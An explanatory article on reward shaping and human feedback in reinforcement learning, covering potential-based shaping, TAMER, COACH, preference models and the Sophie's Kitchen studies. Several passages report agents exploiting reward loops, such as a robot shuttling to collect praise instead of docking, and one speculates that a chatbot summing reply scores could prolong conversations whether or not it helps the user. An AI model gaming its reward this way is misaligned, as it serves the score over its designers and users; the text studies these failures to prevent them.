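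A potential is thus a first guess at how good each state is, which experience later corrects. The ideal guess is each state's value under the best policy. With this potential, every state's best value after shaping is zero. The best action in each state has an expected reward of zero and any other action has a negative one, so even an agent that considered only the next reward would act well. Designers rarely know these values, so they estimate them. In one of the 1999 experiments, an agent crossed a grid with a reward of −1 per step, and each move went the intended way about 80% of the time. Ng and his co-authors used the negative of the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, which is roughly the total reward for the remaining steps.

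Wiewiora also warned that a poor guess can slow learning badly. In tasks where the agent has to find a goal, starting values that are too low can make search time grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Values that are too high are safer, at least when actions have predictable results, because the agent keeps trying whatever it hasn't yet tried. For small problems, Wiewiora recommended filling in the table instead of using shaping. An agent that stores its values in a neural network has no table to fill in, so shaping is still useful, but Bahrpeyma cautions that the equivalence no longer holds exactly.

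### Potentials for actions, and potentials that change

People often want to give advice about actions, such as "brake here", which a potential for states can't express directly. In 2003, Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan therefore extended the rule to potentials that depend on both state and action, with $F = \gamma\Phi(s',a') - \Phi(s,a)$. The sum still telescopes, but the shift is now $-\Phi(s,a)$, which can differ between two actions in the same state. Suppose that braking is worth 10 and accelerating 9 without shaping, and that the advice gives braking a potential of 3 and accelerating 0. With shaping, braking is worth 7 and accelerating 9, so the agent has to add the potentials back before it compares the two. The lecture slides *Different Approaches for Reward Shaping* give this rule as choosing the action with the largest $Q(s,a) + \Phi(s,a)$.

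A designer may also want to improve the potentials while the agent is learning. Earlier proofs had assumed that a state's potential never changes, as Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, pointed out. They showed that it may, provided that each shaping reward uses the potential in force when the agent leaves one state and the potential in force when it arrives at the next:

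$$F_k = \gamma\,\Phi_{k+1}(s') - \Phi_k(s)$$

The next step subtracts $\Phi_{k+1}(s')$, so the terms still cancel and the total is $-\Phi_0(s_0)$, where $\Phi_0$ is the potential function at the start of the path. The potentials must again be bounded, or be zero at the end of a run.

The timing is easy to get wrong in modern systems, because many of them store old experiences and learn from them repeatedly. If a program updates the arrival potential in a stored experience but keeps the old departure potential, the terms no longer match and the proof fails. Bahrpeyma notes that recalculating both with the latest potentials avoids this. But the reward then changes after each update, and the theorem does not show how well the agent will learn from a changing reward.

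### Turning advice into a potential

Someone still has to write the potentials, which can be awkward. A person may know that moving right is usually a good idea without being able to score every state. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) proposed a way to convert any reward for following advice, $A(s,a)$, into potentials automatically.

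Their agent learns a second table of values, $\Phi(s,a)$, alongside the main one. It trains this table on the negative of the advice, so that once learning has settled

$$\Phi(s,a) = -A(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(s',a')\big]$$

Rearranging shows that the shaping reward $\gamma\Phi(s',a') - \Phi(s,a)$ equals $A(s,a)$ on average. So it seems that the agent gets exactly the advice the person gave, and that the theorem still guarantees the best behaviour stays the same.

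The first test was a simplified version of the bicycle problem, on a 20-by-20 grid with the goal in the far corner and a bonus of 1 for every move right or down. When Harutyunyan and colleagues added the bonus directly, the agent got worse over 100 runs as it discovered a loop. With the converted bonus, it learned much faster than an agent without advice. They then trained an agent to balance a pole on a moving cart, with advice to push the cart the way the pole leaned. Converting the advice worked better than four alternatives, including adding it directly.

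Behboudian and colleagues later found that the guarantee fails because the 2015 proof has the agent add back the wrong potential. The proof measures the shift from the start of learning, where it is $-\Phi_0(s,a)$, so a table that begins at zero seems to need no correction. But an agent that chooses an action later in its training faces a shift of $-\Phi_k(s,a)$, where $\Phi_k$ is the table at that moment, and by then the table is full of advice. By the paper's own result, once the second table has settled, the shaping reward equals the advice on average, so the agent is learning from $R + A$, the same sum that produced the loops. Good results over 100 runs can't rule this out, because they don't show which policy the agent would finally settle on.

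Adding back the current table would restore the original ranking of actions but also remove the advice from the agent's choices. Bahrpeyma concludes that advice about actions remains safe only if it influences which action the agent tries and stays out of the reward.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Potential-based shaping preserves which behaviour the designer's original reward favours, even when that reward is mistaken. In the driving example from Knox and colleagues, a car that crashed halfway earned 3 and a parked car earned 0. Both cars start in the same state, so potentials that are zero at the end cannot narrow this gap, and crashing would still score higher than staying parked.

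The theorem also doesn't cover how fast an agent learns, or agents that stop short of the best policy, as most do in large problems. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues tested potential-based shaping on a simulated two-legged robot that had to run at a commanded speed. They used three common shaping rewards, for staying upright, keeping the body at a height of 0.6 metres and holding the legs symmetrically. They trained ten agents with these rewards added directly, ten with them turned into potentials, and ten with no shaping.

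All three groups ran about equally well in the end. The potentials made learning only slightly faster, but they made it more consistent. The variance between the ten runs was 0.946 with potentials, 1.905 with direct rewards and 2.025 with no shaping. Jeon and colleagues then varied the weight of each shaping reward from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. Large direct rewards spoiled the running, especially the reward for staying upright, because a runner's body naturally sways. The potentials worked over a much wider range of weights. They also let the robot depart further from the designer's guess about height. With direct rewards it ran at an average height of 0.596 metres, almost exactly the target, and with potentials at 0.639 metres.

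Jeon and colleagues found that the discounted formula made learning unstable, so they used $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ instead, while the learning algorithm kept its discount factor of 0.99. They accepted that this technically gave up the guarantee. The two formulas differ by only $0.01 \times \Phi(s')$, so the robot in effect received proper potential-based shaping plus a direct reward of one hundredth of the potential. Even so, the benchmark didn't quite test the theorem, and it is better evidence that potentials make rewards easier to tune than that they preserve the best policy in practice.

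Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, kept to the exact formula. In 160 training runs, an agent had to cross a 9-by-9 grid through the single gap in a line of wall or lava. It could see only the 7-by-7 or 5-by-5 area around it. One group of agents had a potential based on the straight-line distance to the goal, and another had one based on the shortest walkable path. A third group got a bonus for each reduction in straight-line distance and no penalty for moving away again.

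None of the 20 agents with the uncharged bonus learned the task, and nearly all their test runs went round in loops. Khabibullaev and Dandekar scored each run from 0 to 1 by its success over the whole of training. On the lava grid, the shortest-path potential raised the average score by 0.27 with the wider view, which was only just statistically significant, and by 0.35 with the narrower one. The straight-line potential made no clear difference, presumably because it often rewards moving towards the lava and away from the gap. Both potentials leave the best policy unchanged, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer either.

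Early in training the shaped agents died more often. The table shows the share of runs that ended in lava during the first 500,000 steps:

| Potential | 7-by-7 view | 5-by-5 view |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5% | 18.7% |
| Shortest path | 28.9% | 43.0% |
| Straight line | 53.3% | 58.2% |

The rule about end states explains why. These potentials run from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal, and lava must also have a potential of 0 because it ends the run. Halfway across, a step into lava therefore earns about 0.5, while the best ordinary step earns about 0.12 with the straight-line potential. Over a whole run, the shaping rewards come to the same total whether the agent reaches the goal or dies, so a fully trained agent has no reason to choose lava, but an untrained one encounters the immediate reward first. These deaths matter little in a simulator but would matter a great deal to a designer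 training a real robot.

On the grid with a wall and the narrower view, three of the ten agents with the shortest-path potential got stuck in loops early in training and never learned, although every agent without shaping did. One possible cause was discounting, which makes $\gamma\Phi(s) - \Phi(s)$ slightly positive when the potential is negative, so an agent gets a small reward for standing still. Khabibullaev and Dandekar raised the potentials by 1 to turn this reward into a small penalty, but two of ten agents still failed, so the cause remains unknown. The study tested one algorithm on two small grids, which is too little to show how common such failures are.

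### Potentials supplied by language and vision models

The guarantee holds for any potentials, however wrong, so potential-based shaping is an attractive way to use judgements from a cheap and unreliable source. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) used a small vision-language model, a program that answers questions about pictures. They showed it pairs of images from a robot task and asked which image in each pair was closer to the goal. They then fitted a scoring model to the answers with the same Bradley–Terry formula as Christiano and colleagues, and used its scores as potentials. They kept every potential below 0.9 so that finishing the task, which earned 1, would still bring a net reward.

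The vision-language models were often wrong. Their accuracy ranged from 47.7% for opening a drawer to 75.3% for opening a microwave. Always picking the same image would have scored 49.5%. On most tasks, one of the models chose the second image in at least 80% of image pairs. Müller and Kudenko still report that their agents learned faster on all seven tasks than with the task reward alone, though only slightly faster on the two where the models' answers were no better than guesses. On a button-pressing task, where the models' accuracy was 59.4%, the agents even learned faster than agents given a detailed reward written by people. When Müller and Kudenko added the scores directly to the task reward, errors in the answers led some agents to settle on poor policies. They trained only five agents for most of these comparisons.

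They also replaced the vision-language model with a program that gave wrong answers at a chosen rate, and trained 20 agents at each rate on a door-opening task. When more than half the answers were wrong, agents tended to start more slowly than agents without shaping. Yet even when every answer was wrong, the agents eventually learned to open the door. The theorem gives reason to hope for this result but doesn't guarantee it, because an agent still has to reach the goal by chance before the task reward can correct the potentials.

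*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026) applies the idea to language models that plan. The language model splits a task into subgoals, such as finding a key and opening a door, and scores the agent's progress on the current subgoal from 0 to 1. These scores are used as the potentials. In a problem with three states, the best policy stayed the same under four sets of potentials, including one with values up to 20 times as large as the task's rewards. The paper does not claim that agents learn faster this way.

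Its proof has a gap where the agent switches from one subgoal to the next. When the agent picks up the key, the shaping reward adds the new state's score for finding the key, which might be 1. On the next step the subgoal is to open the door, so the formula subtracts that state's score for opening the door, which might be 0. The two terms no longer cancel, and the agent keeps a bonus for the finished subgoal. The system also gets a new plan from the language model at regular intervals, so an agent might collect such a bonus more than once. Scoring each arrival state against the new subgoal would make the terms cancel again.

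## What a person's praise or criticism means to the agent

Potential-based shaping requires someone to score every state, but people watching a robot usually give much simpler guidance. Suppose the robot in the corridor steps from B to C and a trainer presses a button marked "good". The program receives the number 1, and its designer must decide what it means. It could be a reward to add to the others, a judgement of how well things will turn out after that step, a sign that the step was better than the robot's usual behaviour, or a statement that the step was correct.

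Each reading predicts something different about how people give feedback:

| What "good" stands for | What a trainer would do if this were right |
|---|---|
| A reward to be summed | Make sure that going round in circles never pays |
| A judgement of the action's long-run worth | Give the same step the same feedback, whatever the robot did before |
| A comparison with current behaviour | Praise an improvement, then stop once it is routine |
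| A message about the correct action | Praise right steps and criticise wrong ones, whatever they add up to |

### TAMER and the long-run worth of an action

TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, treats a person's feedback as a judgement of how good an action is in the long run. A program that gets a reward only at the end of a task has to work out which of its earlier actions deserve the credit. An attentive trainer has already considered where an action leads before she gives feedback. Knox and Stone therefore treat her feedback as a label for what the agent has just done, and TAMER learns from it in three steps.

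The agent first decides which action the signal refers to. One of Knox and Stone's test tasks was Mountain Car, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth between two hills until it can reach the top of one. The car acts about every 150 milliseconds, which is faster than people can react. Knox and Stone assumed that a trainer's delay was equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. If a signal arrives just as a time step ends, that step gets none of the credit, the step before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each. In Tetris, their other task, each action is the placement of a whole piece. The agent acted less than once a second, so trainers could judge each placement separately.

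TAMER updates a model of the trainer that predicts her feedback from features of the state and the action, such as the shape of the Tetris board. When she gives feedback, the program compares it with the prediction and adjusts the weight of each feature in proportion to the error. The model can then estimate her feedback in situations she has never judged.

The agent takes the action with the highest predicted feedback. It doesn't add up future feedback, so its discount factor is 0. The predictions can be inaccurate as long as they rank the actions in each state as the trainer would. The agent in these tests didn't need to try actions at random, because repeated criticism lowers an action's predicted feedback until the agent switches to another.

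In tests of TAMER, human feedback gave agents a quick start but didn't make them better than programs with plenty of time to practise. Nine people trained Tetris agents and 19 trained Mountain Car agents, and at least a quarter of the trainers for each task couldn't program. After two practice runs, the Tetris trainers' agents cleared an average of about 66 lines in their third game, while one earlier program had needed about 120 games to reach 50 lines. Other programs cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games. In Mountain Car, TAMER beat a standard algorithm for the first five attempts, after which a well-tuned version of that algorithm did about as well.

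### Loops created by praise

A myopic agent learns which steps its trainer likes but not where they lead. If something blocks its usual route, it has no reason to look for another. An agent that looked ahead might work out the trainer's goal, so a natural approach is to treat the trainer's feedback as an ordinary reward and raise the discount factor.

People tend to praise more than they criticise, which is a problem. Knox and Stone looked back at 46 people who had trained TAMER agents and found that 45 had given more positive than negative feedback in total, while the other had given equal amounts. Eight of them had Tetris agents that couldn't clear even ten lines a game. In Sophie's Kitchen, a simulated cooking game, about 70% of the feedback was also positive.

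Suppose the trainer in the corridor gives 1 for each step to the right and 5 for docking. She presses "bad" for only half of the robot's steps to the left, so a step left earns −0.5 on average. Docking earns the most, and steps towards the dock earn more than steps away from it, but a robot that steps right and then left gains 0.5 on average and is back where it started. With γ = 0.9, walking from A to the dock is worth 5.95 and moving back and forth between A and B forever is worth about 2.9, so the robot docks. With γ = 0.99, docking is worth 6.9 and moving back and forth is worth 25.4. Because docking ends the praise, an agent that gives enough weight to future rewards will avoid it.

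Knox and Stone call this the positive circuits problem. It is the same kind of reward loop as the circling bicycle's, but it comes from the trainer's feedback instead of a programmer's faulty bonus. To remove the loop whatever the discount factor, the trainer would have to criticise each step back about as much as she praised each step forward. Potential-based shaping makes these deductions automatically.

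Knox and Stone first tested this by reusing their models of the 19 Mountain Car trainers as rewards for new agents. With γ = 1, all 19 agents ended up with the worst possible score, failing to reach the hilltop within 400 steps. With γ = 0.99, 18 of them reached it in that time. Many of the agents with γ = 1 performed well early in training and then got worse as they learned to collect more of the predicted praise.

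But those trainers had taught a myopic agent, and they might have given different feedback to one that looked ahead. Knox and Stone therefore recruited new trainers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. After exclusions, 42 people each trained a simulated robot to find water in a grid of 30 squares, where the shortest route took 19 moves. Each robot had a discount factor of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. The trainers pressed one key to reward the robot and another to punish it. Training stopped when the robot had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps.

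The robots used a new algorithm, VI-TAMER, which keeps TAMER's credit assignment and model of the trainer but treats the model's predictions as rewards and plans ahead. About 40 times per move, it updates the value of all 30 squares. Each square's value becomes the highest sum, across the available moves, of the predicted reward and γ times the value of the next square. This keeps the robot close to the best policy for the feedback so far, so if the robot fails, the likely cause is the learning objective rather than poor learning.

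The success rate fell as the discount factor rose, and the difference between γ = 0 and γ = 0.9 was already statistically significant. In every group, the robots that never reached the water had received a higher ratio of praise to criticism than all those that did. Some trainers noticed that praise wasn't helping, and one with γ = 0.9 wrote that only the punishment key "worked". Most trainers with γ at 0.99 or 1 ended up criticising more than they praised.

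After training, 35 of the 42 models of human feedback (83%) contained at least one loop that would trap an agent with γ = 1. Half of the trainers who mostly criticised still created such a loop. The same article's overview gives the share as 86.6%, but its detailed results give 35 of 42, as does Knox and Stone's earlier report of the experiment, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*.

### Making the task continue

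One way to remove the loops is to turn all feedback into negative numbers, so that the robot gets the highest total reward by ending the run as soon as possible. This works only if every possible ending is good. If a pit were nearer than the water, the robot would head for the pit.

Knox and Stone instead made the task continuing. When the robot reached the water, it went back to the start, and later feedback still counted. In the corridor, a robot that returns to A after docking can collect 7 points every three steps, while one that shuttles collects 0.5 every two steps. With γ = 0.99, repeated docking is worth about 232 and shuttling is still worth 25.4. In a task that never ends, adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change the best policy, so a trainer's generosity to everything the robot does no longer matters.

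They repeated the grid experiment in this form with 107 people. Success no longer fell as γ rose from 0 to 0.99. The group with γ = 0.99 had the highest share of robots that reached the water five times, but its lead over the groups with lower values was not significant. Only γ = 1 still did noticeably worse, which is unsurprising because returns in an endless task can grow without limit.

The robots that looked ahead had also learned more about the goal. Knox and Stone took the successful robots and started them from ten squares off the usual route. With γ = 0.99, 18 of 19 robots reached the water from all ten. When an obstacle blocked the usual route, nine of those 19 found another way. Only one of 14 did so with γ = 0.9, one of 12 with γ = 1, and none with lower values. Some robots may have explored more squares than others during training, which could explain part of the difference in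 the first test.

This remedy requires constantly updating the value of every square, which is practical for 30 squares but not for most real tasks. Knox and Stone tried a planner that considered only routes starting from the robot's current square. The median robot then took 250 steps to reach the water for the first time, compared with 70 for VI-TAMER. They suspect that positive feedback is again the cause. All values start at zero, so squares where the robot has received praise soon have higher values than squares it has never visited. The robot stays near the praised squares, and the trainer never gets a chance to praise moves close to the water.

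Another experiment added a pit that was closer to the start than the water was. VI-TAMER again did best in the continuing version of the task. In the episodic version, robots with the limited planner did better, probably because they were worse at finding loops than robots with VI-TAMER. Knox and Stone recommended myopic learning for practical applications at the time, and left planning ahead in complex tasks as a research problem.

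### COACH and comparison with current behaviour

TAMER assumes that a trainer's opinion of a step depends only on the state and the action. But Knox and Stone suspected in 2009 that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves. In 2017, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested whether people judge the same step differently depending on what the agent did before (*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*).

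In one experiment, people trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing any green ones. In its first two runs, the dog either walked through the green squares, took an unnecessary detour around them, or took the best route. In the third run, every dog took the detour. People judged each step on a slider from −50, for a mild electric shock, to 50, for treats. They gave the first step of the detour an average of 9.8 if the dog had previously crossed the green squares, −18.3 if it had taken the detour, and −10.8 if it had taken the best route. The step was identical each time, so a program that gives it a single fixed score can't represent all these reactions.

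MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that such feedback is closer to an advantage, which is the difference between an action's value and the average value of what the agent currently does:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

In the original corridor, the reward for docking is 10 and γ = 0.9. Suppose the robot goes right half the time on B and always goes right elsewhere. Going right from B is worth 9, and the robot's average return from B is about 7.6, so going right has an advantage of about 1.4. Once the robot always goes right, its average return rises to 9 and the advantage of going right falls to zero, while going left has an advantage of about −1.7. A trainer whose feedback matched the advantage would gradually stop praising a habit the robot had learned. She would also praise a second-best action while the robot usually did something worse, and criticise it once the robot knew the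 best one, much as people did with the dog.

Their algorithm, COACH, uses the feedback to change the policy directly, without a model of the trainer. After feedback $f$, it changes the policy's adjustable numbers $\theta$ by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \frac{\nabla_\theta\, \pi(s,a)}{\pi(s,a)}$$

Here $\pi(s,a)$ is the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$, $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction of change that raises this probability fastest, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. Praise makes an action more likely and criticism makes it less likely. Dividing by the probability corrects for the agent getting more feedback on actions it takes more often. If the feedback equals the advantage on average, this is a standard policy-gradient method, which moves towards a policy that no small change can improve. This is still true if the trainer adds the same amount to her feedback for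 every action in a state. A generally generous trainer therefore does no harm on average here, but her generosity creates loops when an agent adds the feedback up.

MacGlashan and colleagues tried COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. The program applied each signal to the decision made about 0.2 seconds earlier and, with decreasing weight, to decisions before that. For ordinary feedback of 1 or −1, the weight halved in less than half a second. For a special reward of 4, it took almost four minutes to halve, so the trainer could use that reward to reinforce a long sequence of actions. In one exercise, the robot learned to follow a ball, and the trainer used the ball to lead it to a cylinder. The trainer then gave the special reward, and afterward the robot went to the cylinder without the ball.

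The robot learned all five of its tasks with COACH, each in less than two minutes. With TAMER it learned only the three simpler ones and tended to forget what it had learned earlier. MacGlashan and colleagues deliberately reproduced the forgetting. They used many rapid rewards to teach the robot to stay still when it saw the ball, and then taught it to move forward when it saw the cylinder. When it saw both, it correctly stayed still. The trainer rewarded it once for this, and it then moved forward. TAMER had taken the single reward as evidence that its estimate for staying still was too high, and lowered it below the estimate for moving forward. With COACH, any positive feedback makes the action it follows more likely.

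The only trainer in this demonstration was one of the paper's authors, who deliberately used the strategies that COACH was built for. Other people may not give feedback in the form of an advantage. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021), Shah, Halpern and colleagues analysed COACH with feedback based on rewards, on the correct policy or on advantages, and found that it could settle on poor behaviour with any of the three. They proved that a modified version for episodic tasks converges with all of them. With rewards, for example, if a trainer gives 10 for docking and nothing before it, and the program applies each signal only to the latest decision, the robot learns nothing about how to reach the last square. Researchers have also extended COACH to neural networks, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*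 (2019) tested this version on agents that learned from raw images in Minecraft.

### Praise as a message

A dog owner who says "good dog" may be telling the dog that it did the right thing. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues compared this idea with the view that people use rewards as incentives.

They described one learner that tries to collect as much reward as possible and another that tries to work out which policy the trainer has in mind. This second learner starts with a probability for each possible policy, and after every signal it raises the probability of the policies that would explain the signal. Suppose it expects a trainer to praise correct steps nine times in ten and incorrect steps one time in ten. If it begins with no preference between left and right on B, one "good" for going right makes the odds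 9 to 1 that right is correct, and a second makes them 81 to 1. More praise only makes it more certain of the same conclusion, so it gains nothing by going in circles to collect more.

How people handle loops can therefore show which kind of teaching they are using. People who use rewards as incentives should avoid creating loops or remove any that appear, while those who use rewards as messages have no reason to worry about them.

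In the first experiment, 39 people judged single steps by 24 dogs on a 3-by-3 grid. The dogs had to follow a path along two edges of the grid to a house without entering the garden. Feedback ranged from a mild shock through scolding and praise to a few treats. Ho and colleagues also asked each person whether a dog would prefer certain mixtures of reward and punishment to nothing at all. By those answers, 36 of the 39 people had created at least one loop that a dog would enjoy. On average, a dog that followed the path for three steps and came back through the garden would have received more reward than punishment, even with the punishment for entering the garden.

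The kind of reward made little difference. Ho and colleagues repeated the experiment with one group that could use only physical feedback, such as shocks and biscuits, and another that could use only scolding and praise. Loops appeared in the feedback of 36 of the 40 people in the first group and 35 of the 40 in the second. People therefore seem to use even physical rewards largely to signal that an action was correct.

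But the results didn't fit the message theory perfectly. Ho and colleagues grouped the participants in the first experiment by their pattern of feedback. Fifteen praised correct steps and punished wrong ones, as the theory predicts, but another 16 rewarded the dog for stepping onto any part of the path, even when it was walking away from the house. These 16 may have been teaching it to stay on the path before teaching it where to go. A learner that took each reward as a sign of the correct action would have misinterpreted their feedback.

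Further experiments used a single dog that appeared to improve over several days. People gave less praise for correct steps as it improved, which fits the comparison reading behind COACH. But after seven days of perfect performance, their average feedback for those steps was still about 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1, whereas a true advantage would have fallen to zero. By then, the total feedback for the lap through the garden was no longer clearly positive. This weakens the case against incentives somewhat, although the experiment measured only that loop and others may still have been positive.

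In a third set of experiments, people trained programs that actually learned from their feedback, including some designed to collect as much reward as possible. Ho and colleagues concluded from all three sets that people have a strong bias towards using feedback to communicate. Later research on punishment supports a similar conclusion. According to *Punishment is organized around principles of communicative inference*, people expect a harmless punishment that sends a clear message to work as well as a harmful one.

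Treating feedback as a message solves the problem of loops, but the agent can learn less when the trainer rewards only a few steps. If the trainer rewards only the final step into the house, a reward-maximising dog can work backwards from it and learn the whole route. A dog that treats rewards as labels learns only that the final step was correct, unless it already has some idea of which routes people are likely to teach.

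### When a preference is mistaken for a reward

The same problem arises when people compare two clips. The method of Christiano and colleagues, which many later systems adopted, assumes that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Suppose that the robot loses 1 point for each step in the corridor until it docks. One clip shows it walking from A to C, and another shows it walking from C back to A. The robot loses 2 points in each clip, so the method predicts that people will choose between them at random, but most people would surely choose the one in which the robot walks towards the dock.

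Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, assume instead that people compare regret, which is how far a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. A clip's regret is the best return available at its start, minus both the rewards in the clip and the best return still available at its end. Without discounting, the best returns from A and C are −3 and −1. The walk from A to C has a regret of −3 − (−2 − 1) = 0, and the walk back has a regret of −1 − (−2 − 3) = 4. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives a 98% chance that a person prefers the walk from A to C. In earlier work, Knox and others had found that regret predicted people's choices better than total reward did.

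The regret of a single step is the negative of its optimal advantage. COACH's advantage compares an action with the agent's current behavior, whereas the optimal advantage compares it with the best available action and so is never above zero. If people choose by regret, a program meant to fit a reward model learns the optimal advantage instead.

This mistake would be harmless if the program learned the advantage exactly, because the agent would then get the same rewards as under potential-based shaping with ideal potentials. The best behaviour would stay the same at any discount factor. This may help explain why Christiano and colleagues' method works so well even if its assumption about people is wrong.

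In practice, the program learns only an approximation, and comparisons between clips of equal length can't determine the zero point. In this corridor, the exact advantage is 0 for a step right and −2 for a step left from B or C. A program could just as well learn 1.5 and −0.5, because the difference is still 2. A robot that takes the action with the higher number still goes right and docks, but a robot with γ = 1 that adds up the numbers gains 1 point for every round trip between B and C, so it never docks.

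Knox and colleagues compared these two ways of using the learned numbers in 1,080 training runs on 90 small grid worlds. The results differed in only 75 runs. In 73 of those, they could predict which way would do better from whether the task should end and whether the highest-scoring loop had a positive or negative total. An agent that adds up the numbers avoids ending the task if it can find a loop with a positive total, and tries to end it quickly if every loop has a negative total.

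They also added imaginary steps to the training clips, placed after the end of the task and with a reward fixed at zero. This moved the best action's score in each state closer to zero but didn't fully remove the bias. A program that followed the regret model generated all the preferences, so the experiments show what would happen if people chose that way. People may not know the best possible behaviour well enough to do so, and Knox and colleagues accept that regret doesn't describe every human preference.

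They apply the same reasoning to chatbots such as the original ChatGPT. In a conversation, each reply is an action that affects what the user says next. Yet developers trained these systems to maximise the score of one reply at a time, which amounts to setting γ to 0 between replies. Ignoring the rest of the conversation is hard to justify if the scores are rewards, but if they are advantages, choosing the reply with the highest score is already the right policy. The difference would matter if developers used the scores to train a chatbot over whole conversations. Adding them up would make the arbitrary zero point matter again, and if most replies scored above zero, the chatbot could get a higher total by prolonging the conversation, whether or not that helped the user.

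## What the interface lets people say

A trainer who presses "good" may be judging the agent's last step, or she may mean "pick up the bowl next" or "keep trying". An interface with only one button records all of these messages as the same number.

### One slider in a simulated kitchen

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal studied what people try to communicate when they train a learning program. They built Sophie's Kitchen, a computer game in which a simulated robot called Sophie learns to bake a cake. Sophie can turn between a shelf, a table and an oven, and can pick up, put down or use an object. To bake the cake, it must put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them with a spoon, pour the batter into a tray and put the tray in the oven. The kitchen has about 10,000 states, and some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, end the attempt with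 a reward of −1.

Eighteen people trained Sophie for as long as they liked. They earned between $5 and $10, depending on how much of the cake Sophie could then bake without help. They could send a reward between −1 and 1 by dragging the mouse up or down while Sophie kept working. If they began the drag on an object, the interface recorded the reward as being about that object. The learning algorithm, standard Q-learning, ignored this information. Thomaz and colleagues recorded it only because they wanted to know what people had in mind.

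All but one of the players taught Sophie to bake the cake. 15 of the 18 rewarded the bowl or the tray while it was still empty on the shelf in front of Sophie. An empty bowl on a shelf doesn't help make a cake, so these players were presumably telling Sophie what to pick up next, even though the instructions had described the rewards as feedback. Eight players gave fewer than half of their object rewards to the object Sophie had used last.

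Q-learning applies a reward of this kind to the wrong action. Suppose Sophie has just turned to the shelf, and a player rewards the bowl in the hope that Sophie will pick it up. The algorithm assigns the reward to the turn, so Sophie becomes more likely to face the shelf in future but no more likely to choose the bowl over the eggs. If Sophie had instead just put down a spoon it still needed, the same reward would have taught it to put down the spoon.

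Many players tried the object rewards early on and then gave up. Some told the interviewers that these rewards didn't seem to work, and in fact clicking on an object made no difference. General rewards became more frequent as training went on. Players gave an average of 0.77 rewards per action over the whole session, and by the third quarter many were giving about one per action. Thomaz and colleagues think that people were encouraged when they saw Sophie improve. Q-learning benefits most from early rewards, so this timing suits it badly.

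On average, 69.8% of a player's rewards were positive. Good behaviour can't explain this, because most players already favoured praise in the first quarter of training, when Sophie did little right. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that players may have used praise to motivate Sophie, as they would a child, or may have stopped criticising because Sophie showed no reaction to criticism. The players rated their experience of machine learning at 3.7 out of 7 on average, so they weren't quite typical of the public.

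### Separate channels for guidance, criticism and encouragement

The next version of the game gave guidance a channel of its own. Players could right-click on an object to tell Sophie to use it next, and a yellow square appeared around it. They still gave rewards by dragging with the left button. The change to the algorithm was small:

| Step | Rewards only | Rewards and guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (none) | Wait briefly for a click on an object |
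| 2 | Choose an action at random, favouring those with higher learned values | After a click, choose at random among the actions that involve that object; otherwise choose as before |
| 3 | Carry out the action | The same |
| 4 | Wait briefly for a reward | The same |
| 5 | Use the reward to update the action's value | The same |

A guidance click affects only which action Sophie tries. It adds nothing to the return, so players can't create a reward loop by giving guidance.

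With the extra channel, ordinary players needed 49% fewer attempts and 55% fewer actions to train Sophie. Thomaz (2006), in *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, reports that Sophie also failed less often and spent more of its time in states that mattered for the cake. To measure the effect in the best case, one expert trained 20 more agents under a strict protocol. These trials may be the source of the 39% reduction in actions that MacQuarrie (2012) gives in a summary of a later article on the experiments.

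The players knew the recipe and could teach Sophie much of it by clicking on the right object at the right time, so part of this gain has little to do with keeping messages separate. But the click also gives people another way to send a message that would otherwise corrupt the rewards. *The power of combined modalities in interactive robot learning*, which reviews later work, concludes that a guidance option prevents this misuse of rewards and improves learning.

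*Multi-Channel Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Sequential Tasks* includes a channel for subgoals. A program standing in for a person marked adding sugar or lemon juice to a bowl as a subgoal, and the robot received a bonus of 10 for reaching it. The robot learned faster with the bonus. But unlike a guidance click, the bonus is part of the reward, so it could create a reward loop if the robot were able to empty the bowl and start again.

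Thomaz also gave Sophie a visible reaction to criticism. A reward below −0.25 still lowered the value of the last action, but also made Sophie undo that action if possible. If Sophie had just turned left, it turned right, and if it had just picked up an object, it put it down. It couldn't reverse the use of an object, such as tipping flour into the bowl. A player who saw Sophie turn to the oven with the eggs could turn it back with one click, whereas in the original version Sophie might have put them in the oven on its next move.

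Ninety-seven people played one of the two versions on the web:

| Average per player | Original | With undo |
|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts | 6.94 | 4.37 |
| Failed attempts before the first cake | 6.40 | 3.87 |
| Actions before the first cake | 209 | 165 |
| Actions in total | 256 | 224 |

The first three differences were statistically significant, but the drop in total actions was not (p = 0.095), even on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the expected direction. So the undo response clearly made training safer, but it's less certain that it made training shorter. These figures also don't show whether people criticised Sophie more once it reacted, as we would expect if the second explanation for the excess of praise were right. MacQuarrie says only that the change helped players feel that Sophie wasn't ignoring them.

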